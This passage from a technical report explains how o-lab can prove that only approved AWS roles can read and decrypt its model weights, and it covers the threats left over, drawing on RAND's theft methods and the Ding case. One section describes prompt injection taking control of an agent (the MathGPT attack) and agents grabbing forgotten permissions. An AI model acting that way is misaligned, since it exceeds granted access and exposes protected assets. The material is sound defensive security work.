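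Changes to these limits should get the strictest check beforehand, because the analyser is slow to detect them and a mistake can affect every identity in a part of the organisation. Barnett and colleagues describe an internal Amazon tool that checks proposed SCPs by running IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer on them together with the identity-based policies of the principals they affect. o-lab could test a new RCP in the same way, first for forbidden access and then for lost access. If someone had misspelt "Loader" in the exception, the first test would find no unapproved reader among o-lab's roles, but the second would show that the real Loader could no longer load the model. Barnett and colleagues do not report how many bad changes the tool has stopped.

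### Repairing policies automatically

When a check fails, someone has to rewrite the policy. D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024) automate part of this work in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*. Their tool, IAM-PolicyRefiner, uses a log of past requests to narrow the values in a policy while keeping its structure. By default, it replaces a wildcard with the longest prefix that the logged values share. If Trainer had only fetched files under `datasets/2026/`, its permission to get any object would shrink to that folder. Trainer would then lose access to the weight files even if the bucket policy still admitted account 111.

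The refined policy allows every logged request and nothing that the original policy did not allow. On 11 real roles with three months of logs, the tool removed 76 per cent of the permitted actions on average and took less than six seconds per role on a 96-processor machine.

But the tool treats past use as evidence of need. If Trainer had downloaded the weights during those three months, the refined policy would preserve its access. o-lab should use its approved set to decide who keeps access, whatever the log contains.

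A variant of the tool suits this purpose better because it starts from unwanted requests and adds a deny statement to block them. A solver's counterexamples could supply those requests. In a test on six roles, the default method produced a statement that denied everything, because the unwanted actions belonged to different services and their names shared no prefix. Letting the tool list actions separately fixed this and reduced the permitted actions by 57 per cent on average.

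*Automatically Tightening Access Control Policies with RESTRICTER* (Wu, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) uses logs to add conditions to rules in Cedar, AWS's language for permissions inside applications. For example, if conference reviewers only open papers in their own field, the tool restricts them to those papers. It found suitable general conditions for six of eight deliberately loose rules. *Quantitative Policy Repair for Access Control on the Cloud* instead tightens a policy until the number of requests it allows falls below a limit. That is a poor target for weights, because even one unapproved reader is too many, and a policy below the limit could still allow one.

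Language models can also propose repairs. In *CloudFix*, Hall, Ungaro and Eiers (2025) gave a model a faulty AWS policy, lists of requests the policy should allow and deny, and a solver's report on which statements caused the errors. The solver checked each proposed repair, for up to five rounds. With 10 requests per policy, the method fully repaired 84 per cent of 282 policies from a user forum, compared with 48 per cent without the solver's report. With 50 requests per policy, it fully repaired 2.5 per cent.

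The failed repairs would be dangerous in a key policy because the model sometimes dropped restrictions on network addresses, left out deny statements or replaced the intended principal with a whole account. The last mistake is the one that let Trainer decrypt. Hall and colleagues used small open models with three to eight billion parameters, so the success rates probably understate what current models can do.

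The other weakness is that the solver checks only the listed requests, and a better model would not fix this. A repair can pass all 50 and still give access to a stranger nobody listed. For o-lab, the solver should check each proposed repair against the whole claim. It could then reject bad proposals from any model, though someone would still have to check that Loader and Release work after the repair.

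### The cost for research teams

Research roles change often, and a refused change can hold up an experiment. According to AWS, many customers review developers' policies by hand before deployment, which slows development. AWS has an interest in saying so because it sells the automated alternative, but its account is plausible. Hall and colleagues describe a common workaround, which they consider risky, in which administrators grant far too much access at first and narrow it later. Better tools for writing policies may make this workaround less tempting. AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot adds Java support and Terraform-aware policy generation* (2026) describes a free tool that drafts a policy from a program's code.

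None of these sources measures how much time research teams lose. The nearest evidence comes from D'Antoni and colleagues, who tested how well policies based on the early part of a log would have covered a role's later requests. For six of the 11 roles, a refined policy based on the first 5 per cent of requests allowed everything in the full log. But for one role, a policy based on the first 10 per cent allowed only 62 per cent of all requests. Half the log was enough for every role. The roles with the worst results had created resources early on and later deleted them or moved the data elsewhere, which is probably common in research too.

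The solver adds little delay, and waiting for a person to approve a change is likely to take far longer. With the RCP in place, o-lab could let research roles in account 111 change daily without reviewing each edit for direct access to the bucket. It would run the full check only for changes to the RCP, to who controls Loader and Release, and to where those roles can write copies. A researcher who needed a new role to read the weights would still have to wait for an organisation-level change.

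## Choosing an analyser and judging how far to trust it

If a solver finds no request that violates o-lab's claim, it has shown that a formula has no solution. That result applies to o-lab's real bucket only if four things are true:

- **The model is right.** The formula covers every request that AWS's authorisation engine would allow.
- **The solver is right.** When it reports that a formula has no solution, there really is none.
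- **The input is complete.** The analyst supplied every policy and grant that could allow access.
- **AWS enforces the decision.** S3 and KMS ask the engine about every request and obey the answer.

The evidence for these assumptions varies in strength, and some of it depends on which analyser o-lab uses.

### Testing the model against the engine

Outsiders cannot compare an analyser's model with AWS's engine line by line, because the engine is closed source. Barnett and colleagues, who work at AWS, could see the code. They published the results of a conformance test, which gives the same inputs to several programs and compares the outputs. They used three programs:

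- the model in IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, their tool for combining policies
- the engine's own Java code
- a program they wrote by hand from AWS's public documentation

Each test case paired a request with a set of policies attached to particular identities and resources. The researchers generated every combination of policy types and outcomes, where each policy could allow the request, explicitly deny it or not mention it. They didn't generate policies at random because most random combinations are meaningless. This produced about 1,500 cases, designed to exercise every path through the code that combines policies.

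The model and the engine gave the same results on all of them. The program written from the documentation missed two edge cases, and AWS has since corrected the documentation. One involved `NotPrincipal`, which applies a statement to everyone except the principals it names. The documentation had not fully explained how this works with permissions boundaries. AWS now warns customers not to use `NotPrincipal` in a deny statement for users or roles that have a boundary. o-lab could easily have had this problem, because `NotPrincipal` looks like a natural way to deny everyone except Loader and Release. An analyser built from the old documentation alone could have had the same two gaps.

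The test assumed that Zelkova translates each single policy correctly. There are countless ways to write a policy that allows a given request, and the researchers did not try to cover them. If Zelkova mishandled some unusual condition, the 1,500 cases would probably not reveal it. Barnett and colleagues justify the assumption by citing Zelkova's earlier testing and years of use. According to its operators' talk, *Zelkova*, the service has grown to more than a billion solver queries a day. Heavy use should expose crashes and false alarms, but if Zelkova misses someone who can read the weights, no error message appears and the mistake could go unnoticed for a long time. The test is therefore good evidence about delegation, which lets Trainer get the weight files, but weak evidence about conditions.

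AWS's work on its authorization engine shows how hard it is to capture every detail. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how Amazon spent four years rewriting the engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool for proving that code meets a formal specification. The team proved that the new engine meets its specification and also proved 52 properties of the specification, including the rule that a deny overrides any allow. The new engine went into production in early 2024.

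A proof of this kind is only useful if the specification describes the behaviour customers already rely on. During 2023, the team ran the new engine alongside the old one on live requests, gradually increasing the share from 0.1 to 100 per cent. This exposed details of the old engine's behaviour that the specification had missed, even after extensive laboratory tests. The team deployed eight versions for comparison, and the last agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, or about 12 days of traffic at a billion requests per second.

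These results are a reason to trust the engine, but also to be cautious about models of it. People who could read the engine's code still missed details that only live traffic revealed, so 1,500 generated cases are unlikely to cover every such detail. Barnett and colleagues do not report a proof that their formulas match the Dafny specification, although one would be valuable.

AWS's newer policy language, Cedar, avoids some of this difficulty. *Cedar*, the paper that presents it, explains that the designers made sure the language could be translated exactly into logic. They also run millions of automated tests to compare the working code with a formal model. But S3 and KMS policies use the older language, so o-lab cannot switch to Cedar to protect its bucket.

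### Solver errors, missing policies and enforcement

Solvers are large programs and have sometimes given wrong answers. One bug in cvc5 went unnoticed for more than a year and a half, though it affected arithmetic with real numbers, which Zelkova's formulas do not use. If a solver wrongly reports a solution, an analyst can find the mistake by checking the counterexample against the policies. A wrong report that no solution exists is more dangerous because there is no example to check. Zelkova accepts the first answer from any of its solvers, so a single faulty solver could decide the result. For a claim about weights, o-lab could run its own query on two solvers and investigate any disagreement. Most queries take less than a second, so this would add little time.

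If the analyst leaves out a grant, a bucket policy or a role's own policy, the solver may miss a reader. Leaving out an SCP, an RCP or a permissions boundary can only make the solver report too many readers, because these policies only limit access. A proof that succeeds without them is therefore still valid. o-lab should first collect everything that can grant access, and add the limiting policies only if it needs them to rule out false alarms.

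No policy analysis can check that AWS enforces the engine's decisions. Chakarov and colleagues explain that the engine is part of a software kit that AWS's service teams use to authorise requests. S3 therefore has to describe each request correctly to the engine and apply its decision. If a bug made S3 send the wrong file name, the engine could make a correct decision about the wrong file. o-lab can have Trainer try to download a weight file and confirm that the attempt fails. A few tests like this prove little about other requests, but they could reveal a serious fault in enforcement or a policy that the analyst forgot. AWS staff who might bypass the engine are a separate threat.

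### When the answer is "unknown"

According to Backes and colleagues, Zelkova returns "unknown" if a policy contains something it can't handle or if the solvers run out of time. Solvers can run out of time even on easy questions. *CloudSec* reports that Z3 hung when checking whether a rule for paths matching `/sys1*` is stricter than one for `/*`. It is, since every path that starts with "/sys1" also starts with "/", and cvc5 proved it. In another comparison, with a few wildcards and two deny rules, Z3 found the proof and cvc5 hung.

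A timeout and an "unknown" answer should be treated alike, because the software does not always distinguish them properly. Z3Prover, which develops Z3, published a fix for a bug that made one mode of the solver run until its time limit when it should have returned "unknown". The formula that triggered the bug had many solutions, because any two different functions that assign true or false to every integer satisfy it. The failure therefore did not mean that there was no solution.

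The deployment system should approve a change only if the solver reports that the violation query has no solution, so a result of "unknown" must count as a failed proof. A system that blocks a change only when the solver finds a counterexample would let through every change the solver can't analyse. An insider could then hide a grant to an unapproved role by writing a pattern so difficult that the solver times out.

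o-lab then has to find out whether the change is safe. It can try another solver, ask about one role at a time or rewrite the policy with fewer wildcards. It can also simplify the difficult condition in a way that never hides access:

1. If the condition is in an allow statement, assume that every request meets it.
2. If the condition is in a deny statement, assume that no request meets it.
3. Run the violation query again.

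The simplified formula covers every request that the real policies allow, and possibly some that they don't. If it has no solution, the original claim is true. If it has a solution, o-lab must check whether the real condition would have blocked the request that the solution represents.

For example, suppose o-lab's bucket policy accepted requests from account 111 only if they had certain tags, and the tag pattern made the solver time out. o-lab could leave the tag condition out of its model of the policy. In this simplified model, Trainer could get every weight file, but K's policy would still prevent it from decrypting them. The violation query would therefore have no solution, and the proof would succeed without the solver analysing the tags.

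### The available analysers

o-lab could use AWS's own service, write its own analyser or adapt a research tool. Stedi, a company whose software stores and processes data for other businesses, wrote its own, which Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023), in *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*, describe. For Azure, Microsoft's cloud, Parisel (2025), in *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach*, presents a tool called Belshazaar. The dates in the table are those of the published descriptions.

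| Analyser | What it models | Main published result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAM Access Analyzer | Most AWS policy types, for certain resources | Agreement with the engine on about 1,500 cases, if it uses IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer | Maintained by AWS |
| Stedi's analyser | The policies on AWS roles, without conditions | Found a role with unexpected access | In-house; 2023 |
| CloudSec | Policy languages that the user defines | Proved claims about more than 3,000 policies | Open source; 2023 |
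| Quacky | AWS and Azure policies | Counts the requests a policy allows | Open source; 2022 |
| Model by Gouglidis and colleagues | Google Cloud roles and inherited permissions | Checked three examples from Google's documentation | Example code; 2023 |
| Belshazaar | Wildcards in Azure roles | Expanded patterns over a catalogue of 15,481 actions | Open source; 2025 |

A published description of a tool is weak evidence that anyone still maintains it, so o-lab should check for recent updates before relying on it. Updates matter because policy systems change. For instance, AWS introduced RCPs in late 2024, after the papers on Stedi's analyser and CloudSec were published. An older tool that ignores RCPs will only cause false alarms, but one that ignores a new way to grant access could miss someone who can read the weights.

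**AWS's service** is the sensible starting point, because AWS maintains it and can test its models against the real engine. But o-lab cannot inspect it or run arbitrary queries on it, such as the one that combines the file and the key. In 2025, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer was available only inside Amazon.

**Stedi's analyser** gives full control over the query, but an in-house tool like this needs a lot of work. Stedi wanted to prove that its own staff and systems could never access customers' data. The analyser uses Z3 to compare each role with a list of permissions. It marks a role "allowed" if the role has all of them, "prohibited" if the role has none and usually "inconclusive" if the role has some. In one test, the list contained permissions to read and write any object. Stedi expected three allowed roles and no inconclusive ones, but found an inconclusive role that could read every object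 and write none.

For model weights, that role would be an unapproved reader, so o-lab should check only for read access. A role that can read even one weight file should fail the check, whatever its other permissions.

The 2023 version analysed only the policies on roles. In o-lab's accounts, it would have reported Trainer as a reader, because it ignored K's policy, which blocks decryption. With the faulty draft bucket policy, it would have missed that Pipeline and KeyAdmin could get the files, since their access came from the bucket policy alone. Jeon and colleagues expected no difficulty in adding resource-based policies. That seems optimistic, given that Barnett and colleagues needed a new modelling language to handle delegation properly.

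Stedi's analyser was fast enough for this purpose. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated policies, half took less than 58 milliseconds and 90 per cent took less than 265, but one took 12.6 seconds. The team had seen other cases take a minute or more. The analyser translated every wildcard into a regular expression, which is simpler than Zelkova's mixture of methods but slower.

An in-house analyser also needs its own conformance test. AWS's decision on a download from another account depends on four results, one from the role's own policy, one from its permissions boundary and two from the bucket policy (for the role and for its account). Each result has three possible outcomes, so there are at most 81 combinations. o-lab could set these up in test accounts with a harmless file, send real requests and compare AWS's decisions with the analyser's. Conditions and wildcards would need further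 cases.

Of the results published outside Amazon, **CloudSec**'s is the closest to o-lab's claim. CloudSec has been applied to Tapis, a platform that scientists use to run computations and manage data. For one project, it proved that only users with the role "admin-scientist" could read or write files in a protected folder. It needed two solvers, Z3 and cvc5, because neither could find all the proofs alone. Support for AWS was still planned in 2023. CloudSec combines policies by taking everything they allow and removing everything they deny, which suits a single AWS policy but would not handle delegation between accounts.

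**Quacky** measures how much a policy allows. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) explains that it does this by counting the solutions of the policy's formula. To compare policies P and Q, a counting solver counts the requests that only P allows (P ∧ ¬Q) and those that only Q allows (Q ∧ ¬P). If P describes o-lab's actual access and Q the approved access, the first count must be zero. Counting is more useful for deciding which of many faulty policies to repair first than for this check.

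**For Google Cloud**, Gouglidis and colleagues built their model from public documentation because Google has not published a formal definition of its permission system. They do not report comparing the model with Google's engine, and their examples leave out conditions. One example grants permissions to a group of three people, and the model lists each person separately. A real analysis would need the current members of every group, since adding someone to a group can give them read access without changing any policy.

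**Belshazaar** solves a narrower problem, working out exactly which actions an Azure role allows. A role lists the actions it allows and can also list actions to subtract, and both lists may contain wildcards. The tool looks up every matching action in Microsoft's catalogue. For one pattern, five actions remained after reading and deleting were subtracted. Belshazaar does not determine who holds a role, so it could provide only part of a proof about who can read the weights.

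### Whether a proof is necessary

In *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk for the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec, Kaushik (2022) argued that Zelkova's formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary" for this kind of problem. Kaushik had helped build a simplified version of Zelkova and still encouraged companies to use such tools, especially before deployment. The criticism is worth testing on o-lab's own mistakes.

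The faulty draft bucket policy partly supports the objection. Its only condition concerned the organisation identifier, which could be "o-lab", something else or missing. Trying one request of each kind would have shown that the policy admits callers with no identifier. A simple text search for `ForAllValues` in allow statements would also have found the fault. But the tester would have had to think of a missing identifier, and whoever wrote the search would have had to know that `ForAllValues` is risky, whereas the solver found the counterexample without either insight.

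Delegation supports the objection more strongly, because an accurate model of AWS's rules matters much more there than the solver. o-lab has only five roles, so a program could test whether each one can get and decrypt each weight file. It would reach the same result as the solver if it combined the policies correctly. If it required both the bucket policy and the role's policy to allow access, it would miss that Trainer can get the files, and so would a solver given the same wrong rule.

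Simple enumeration would still work at a larger scale. With 10,000 roles and 1,000 weight files, checking both permissions would take 20 million decisions, or about 33 minutes of computing at a tenth of a millisecond each. Parisel mentions a tool called IAM Lens that evaluates AWS policies offline, which might be a useful basis for a program that does this. Enumeration does as well as a solver if the principals, files and actions are all known and the policies have no conditions, or only conditions with a few possible values.

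Enumeration becomes impractical when a request can vary in too many ways, for example in its network address or in a role name that a stranger might choose. The program would then have to group the values that the policies treat alike and test one from each group, as D'Antoni and colleagues did for network addresses. Grouping strings correctly when several wildcard patterns overlap is much harder, which is a good reason to use a solver.

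o-lab can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping its policies simple. It could require the bucket policy and K's key policy to name exact accounts or roles, with no wildcards in the principals and no conditions in the allow statements. A short program could reject any policy that breaks these rules, then compare the names with an approved list. Backes and colleagues rightly call text searches for known mistakes unsound, because they miss mistakes that nobody anticipated. A program that rejects everything outside a simple approved form does not have this weakness, though it would also reject many harmless policies. That is acceptable for two policies that rarely change, but probably not for hundreds of research roles.

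Kaushik also warned that a verification is only as strong as its specification. This applies to enumeration as much as to solvers. o-lab's claim about direct readers was true even though Pipeline could become Loader, so no method of checking that claim would have revealed the problem. Kaushik also argued that Zelkova's way of comparing two policies makes broad specifications hard to write. o-lab's claim is an example, since it depends on a bucket policy, a key policy and the policies on every role.

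Giving up the solver wouldn't save much work either. Most of the work is collecting the policies, modelling AWS's rules and writing the right claim, and o-lab would have to do all of that for a reliable enumeration too.

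## Threats that remain when the access list is correct

Loader is in o-lab's approved set, so the proof about direct readers still holds when Loader fetches and decrypts the weights. The person running Loader might be an honest engineer, a bribed engineer, or a thief with stolen credentials. In all three cases, S3 and KMS receive the same request from the same role, and the policies allow it.

An insider may not know she is helping a thief. RAND explains that a recruiter can pretend to be anyone and invent a story that suits the employee's beliefs. An engineer who thinks AI is advancing too fast might hear from someone who claims to want to slow it down. Or the recruiter might ask her for a small favour, such as copying one file, and then threaten to report her unless she does more.

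Stealing credentials can be easier than recruiting someone who has access. RAND mentions a $400-a-month criminal service for tricking people out of their passwords, which works even when they also sign in with a second factor. It also cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes uploaded to GitHub, a site for sharing code, contained an unprotected password or key. Loader's credentials are temporary, so an old leak is less useful, but a thief with a fast connection could copy 2 terabytes in about half an hour.

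### Counting the people behind a role

Companies often let staff sign in to cloud roles through a separate login system, which manages groups of users and controls which roles each group may use. The cloud's policies may show only that a role trusts the login system, so an administrator could add hundreds of people to a group without changing the solver's answer.

To count the people behind Loader, o-lab must collect names from several systems. Suppose it has approved Pipeline as an indirect reader because Pipeline starts the loading jobs. The figures below are invented.

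| Way to control Loader | Where o-lab finds the names | People | Not already counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in as Pipeline, then take on Loader | Login system | 30 | 30 |
| Log in to a server that runs under Loader | Login lists of the servers | 25 | 14 |
| Change the loading program alone | Code repository | 40 | 22 |
| Add people to any of these groups | Administrators of the login system | 6 | 4 |

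If P, S, C and A are the four groups, in the order of the table, then:

People(Loader) = P ∪ S ∪ C ∪ A

The groups have 101 memberships in total, but some people belong to more than one group, so there are 70 distinct people. This is three and a half times RAND's cap of 20 people who may copy the weights. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a year, as in the earlier illustration, the chance that at least one of the 70 is compromised is about 51 per cent.

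The last column depends on the order of the rows. If o-lab stopped letting people log in to the servers, the total would fall by at most 14, because some of those 14 may also be able to change the program. o-lab therefore has to recalculate the union after each change. It should also repeat the count regularly, since people join and leave groups.

Emergency access needs particular attention. Experts told RAND that even in well-defended systems, a few people in operations or the legal department may have special access to sensitive material, sometimes including all the encryption keys. Policy analysis will find an emergency role in the cloud account, but it won't find a password for that role kept in an office safe.

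An attacker might also bypass the 70 people by breaking the login system. In 2022, a criminal group breached Okta, a company that runs login systems for others, and RAND reports that this gave the group access to 366 companies. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders forged digital tokens that Microsoft's cloud accepted as proof of identity. A thief with a forged token for an approved role could read the weights without help from anyone at o-lab.

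### What policy analysis does to RAND's 38 attack methods

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, which fall into nine categories. The table sorts them by how much a correct policy proof would help, assuming the proof covers the key, every known copy and indirect routes. "Removed" means the method no longer works against the weights. "Narrowed" means it works only through the smaller number of people, programs or places that can still reach the weights. The sorting is a judgement and does not come from RAND.

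| Category | Removed | Narrowed | Untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Undermining the access control system | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Physical access | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Supply chain attacks | 0 | 2 | 1 |
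| Human intelligence | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| **Total** | **1** | **20** | **17** |

Policy analysis removes only one of the 38 methods, the exploitation of incorrect configuration, and only part of that one. The method also covers open firewalls and databases without passwords, which cloud access policies do not describe. Even so, a single method can account for many losses. RAND cites a collection of more than 20,000 reported US data breaches, over 11 per cent of which involved an organisation disclosing information by accident.

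The 20 narrowed methods include all eight in the first two categories (running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials). Exploiting a flaw in an office computer, stealing a laptop or leaving an infected USB stick in the car park is of little use to a thief if nothing on the affected computer can reach Loader or Release. Bribery, extortion and planting a spy among job applicants still work, but the thief has to find or place someone who can control an approved role.

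Narrowing access helps less against the strongest attackers. RAND distinguishes an attacker who knows two unpublished software flaws from one who knows 50, and expects some states to know that many. Such a state might break into one machine after another until it reached Loader.

Four of the untouched methods attack the access control system itself, for example by breaking its encryption or exploiting a bug in its code. The proof assumes that this system works. Two others depend on the company's leaders, who might grant access in a secret deal or under pressure from an investor. The leaders could add the thief's role to the approved set, and the proof would still succeed.

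### Attacks without a request for the file

Once Loader has put the weights into the accelerators' memory, a thief may be able to take them without requesting them from S3, for example by exploiting a flaw in software on the same machine. RAND describes LeftoverLocals, a flaw revealed in January 2024 that let a malicious program read other programs' data from a graphics chip's memory, possibly including model weights. Flaws in Ray, a system that many leading AI companies use to run their models, let attackers compromise models and access sensitive data. A short access list means fewer machines and programs to keep free of such flaws.

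A thief who steals a disk of encrypted weights can't read them without the key, but a running computer has both the keys and the weights in its memory. In a cold boot attack, the thief freezes the memory chips with liquid nitrogen, restarts the computer with special software and reads what remains in memory. Thieves have used force to get into data centres. RAND mentions a break-in at one in Chicago where thieves incapacitated the guard and took servers. It was the fourth break-in there in two years.

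Side-channel attacks recover secrets from a machine's radio emissions, sound or power use. Researchers have extracted decryption keys this way from outside a room, with equipment costing $3,000. A 256-bit encryption key is only 32 bytes long, so it could leak even if side channels are too slow to carry a whole model, as RAND says many people think.

A thief can also use the model's public interface like any other customer. Each answer carries a little information about the weights, and in model extraction the thief tries to reconstruct them from many answers. Researchers have recovered one component, the embedding matrices, from several OpenAI models this way. Some of the experts RAND consulted called extraction very easy, while others called it obviously infeasible. In model distillation, the thief avoids the difficulty of recovering the original weights by training a new model to imitate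 the answers.

Neither attack involves a storage request from the customer, so an access policy cannot distinguish either one from normal use. For SL3, RAND recommends limiting how fast each set of credentials can query the model and looking for suspicious patterns across all users. Looking across users matters because one attacker can open many accounts.

The cloud provider's staff and services are another risk. An administrator at the provider might be able to reach a machine's memory or change the software that enforces the policies. Outsiders can also exploit the provider's mistakes. RAND cites ChaosDB, an attack on Microsoft's Azure cloud that allowed remote takeover of customers' accounts. o-lab could encrypt the weights with a key kept outside the cloud, which would protect the stored copy from the provider. But the weights normally have to be decrypted to run the model, so this would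 not protect them on the provider's accelerators.

### Thefts and leaks at AI developers

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, shows what a trusted employee can take. According to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026), court records show he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023. Prosecutors said he uploaded it to his personal Google Cloud account. He downloaded it to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he resigned. The material described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that coordinates thousands of chips. None of these sources mentions model weights.

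Ding's job gave him access to confidential information about Google's AI data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The Washington Times (2026) quoted a US Justice Department official as saying that he "abused his privileged access". Prosecutors said that an intern used Ding's badge several times while Ding was in China, to make it seem that he was at the office. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* adds that he was promoting his own company, Zhisuan, on that trip.

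A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported on 20 August that a judge had thrown out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

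On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day short of 12 months in prison for the trade-secret thefts, followed by two years of supervised release. He must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

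A policy proof would probably not have stopped Ding, because he seems to have had permission to see what he took. An analysis might have helped if it had revealed that he could read files he did not need for his work, but the published accounts do not show whether he could.

Limits on outgoing data might not have stopped him either. At a generous 1 megabyte per page, 2,000 pages total 2 gigabytes, which he could have taken in two months under RAND's suggested quota of 1 gigabyte per researcher per month. A one-terabyte model would take 83 years under the same quota, as calculated earlier, so his success with documents is weak evidence that an employee could take weights the same way. For technical know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing the information into compartments so that fewer people know all of it. The experts they consulted thought that even the weakest category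 of attacker could easily exploit people to get it.

In 2023, Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords, keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. RAND explains that an access token, a piece of text that gives its holder access, covered more data than the researchers intended. A policy analyser could have reported the excess access, but only if it treated tokens as grants of permission in addition to reading the access policies.

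Other thieves signed in as employees. RAND reports that Lapsus$, a loosely organised group that included teenagers, got sensitive information from Microsoft and Nvidia, among others. Among other methods, the group sent messages tailored to deceive particular people and took over their phone numbers. A policy proof can't prevent such a sign-in, but it can show in advance what a thief could reach from each account.

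The model leaks counted by RAND involved Meta in 2023 and Mistral, a French developer, in early 2024. A proof about the developer's own storage would help against such a leak only if the copy came from that storage and the person who took it wasn't approved to read it. The proof can't protect a copy that the developer has given to someone else.

### AI agents as credential holders

An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running commands and calling other services. It needs credentials, either for its own role or from the person who started it. AWS applies the same policies to its requests as to any other program's.

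An attacker may be able to take control of an agent by writing text for it to read. RAND describes an attack on MathGPT, an application that used the language model GPT-3 to turn users' questions into code. The attacker wrote an input that made the model produce harmful code, which gave access to the application's environment variables, settings in which programs often keep passwords and keys.

The people behind an agent's role therefore include everyone who can give the agent text to read, such as a colleague who files a bug report or a stranger whose web page the agent visits. If o-lab let such an agent use Pipeline, o-lab could no longer put an upper limit on the number of people behind Loader.

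Agents can also misuse access without an attacker. An agent that fails to finish a task one way may try others, including using permissions its developers had forgotten. It can do this much faster than a person. o-lab should assume, as it does for a compromised job, that an agent might use any permission it has.

Policy analysis suits this problem well. o-lab can give each agent its own role, keep these roles out of the approved set, and search backwards from Loader and Release to check that no agent role can reach the weights. The result covers any series of permitted requests, as long as the search includes policy edits. It does not cover software flaws or a password that an agent finds in a file. It also cannot distinguish an agent from an engineer if the agent uses the engineer's credentials, because AWS would identify both by the engineer's role.

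### Measures for the remaining threats

**Approval by two people** makes a single bribed or careless insider less dangerous. o-lab would not want two people to approve every server restart, so it could require their approval for changes to the loading program and let the approved version run automatically. For SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that handles the weights can take effect. Without the delay, an attacker who controlled two employees' computers could propose a change and approve it overnight.

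A short, proved list makes the approval step easier to apply and more effective. o-lab needs the step only for the few roles that lead to the weights, and the proof rules out a forgotten role that could bypass it. The number of people still matters, because with the 70 people behind Loader, the chance that at least two are compromised in a year is about 16 per cent, on the same assumptions as before.

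**Limits on outgoing data** work even if the thief has an approved role. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce them on every connection to the location that stores the weights, for example through low-capacity cables. It suggests that the total data sent out per year be at most 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits per second.

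This would severely restrict a public service. At four bytes per token, 25 kilobits per second is enough for about 800 tokens per second, and a busy data centre would need to send far more. RAND says the right threshold needs more research. RAND also allows several separate setups, each with its own copy of the weights, and o-lab could give each one its own limit. But a thief who controlled 20 setups could take a full copy in a year.

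A short access list saves a lot here, because only machines that can get the weights need slow connections. A proof also makes the speed limit more reliable. If a forgotten role let an ordinary server read the weights, the thief could send them out through that server's fast connection.

**Interfaces that use the weights without returning them** reduce the number of people who can read the weights through each role, because only reviewed programs can read the files. Reviewers also have to catch programs that leak the weights indirectly. RAND warns that an engineer could extract the weights from a program that lets users choose any loss function (the formula that scores a model's output) and returns the score.

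This measure benefits most from a policy proof. Without one, the company might tell everybody to use the interface while an old role still allows direct downloads. A short access list also means less work for the security team, which must review every program that can read the weights.

**Confidential computing** protects weights while the model is running. The processor creates an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, that other software on the machine can't read. RAND wants the key for the weights to be created inside this area and never leave it. Only audited code would run there, and that code could output only the model's answers. This would protect the weights from many insiders and from software flaws elsewhere on the machine.

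In mid-2024, RAND considered confidential computing on graphics chips too new for production use, and the versions then available did not protect against physical attacks. Its experts nevertheless agreed overwhelmingly that it was an important next step. A short access list makes confidential computing easier to run because o-lab has fewer programs to audit and fewer attestation conditions to maintain. The list also has to be complete, since one approved reader outside the protected area would expose the weights again.

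**Insider-threat programmes** address the risk that employees themselves pose. At SL3, RAND recommends background checks for all employees, with extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or other sensitive systems. Staff also learn to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on convicted employees who had taken data out of their organisations. In almost 40 per cent of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

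The cost of screening rises with the number of people. For the 70 people behind Loader, o-lab would need 140 screenings a year, compared with 40 if it reduced the number to 20. The list of roles isn't enough, because o-lab has to know whom to screen.

A short list also makes unusual activity easier to spot. If Loader normally reads the files only when a server starts, o-lab can investigate any other download. It could also set up a honeypot, a fake copy of the weights that nobody has a reason to open, and raise an alarm if anyone does. RAND includes honeypots at SL3 but notes that many experts think they don't work.

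A thief who sees a short access list knows whom to bribe or threaten. o-lab should keep the names confidential and protect the people listed. RAND asks for active protection of those who handle sensitive material only at SL5, but a developer with few authorised people may need it earlier.
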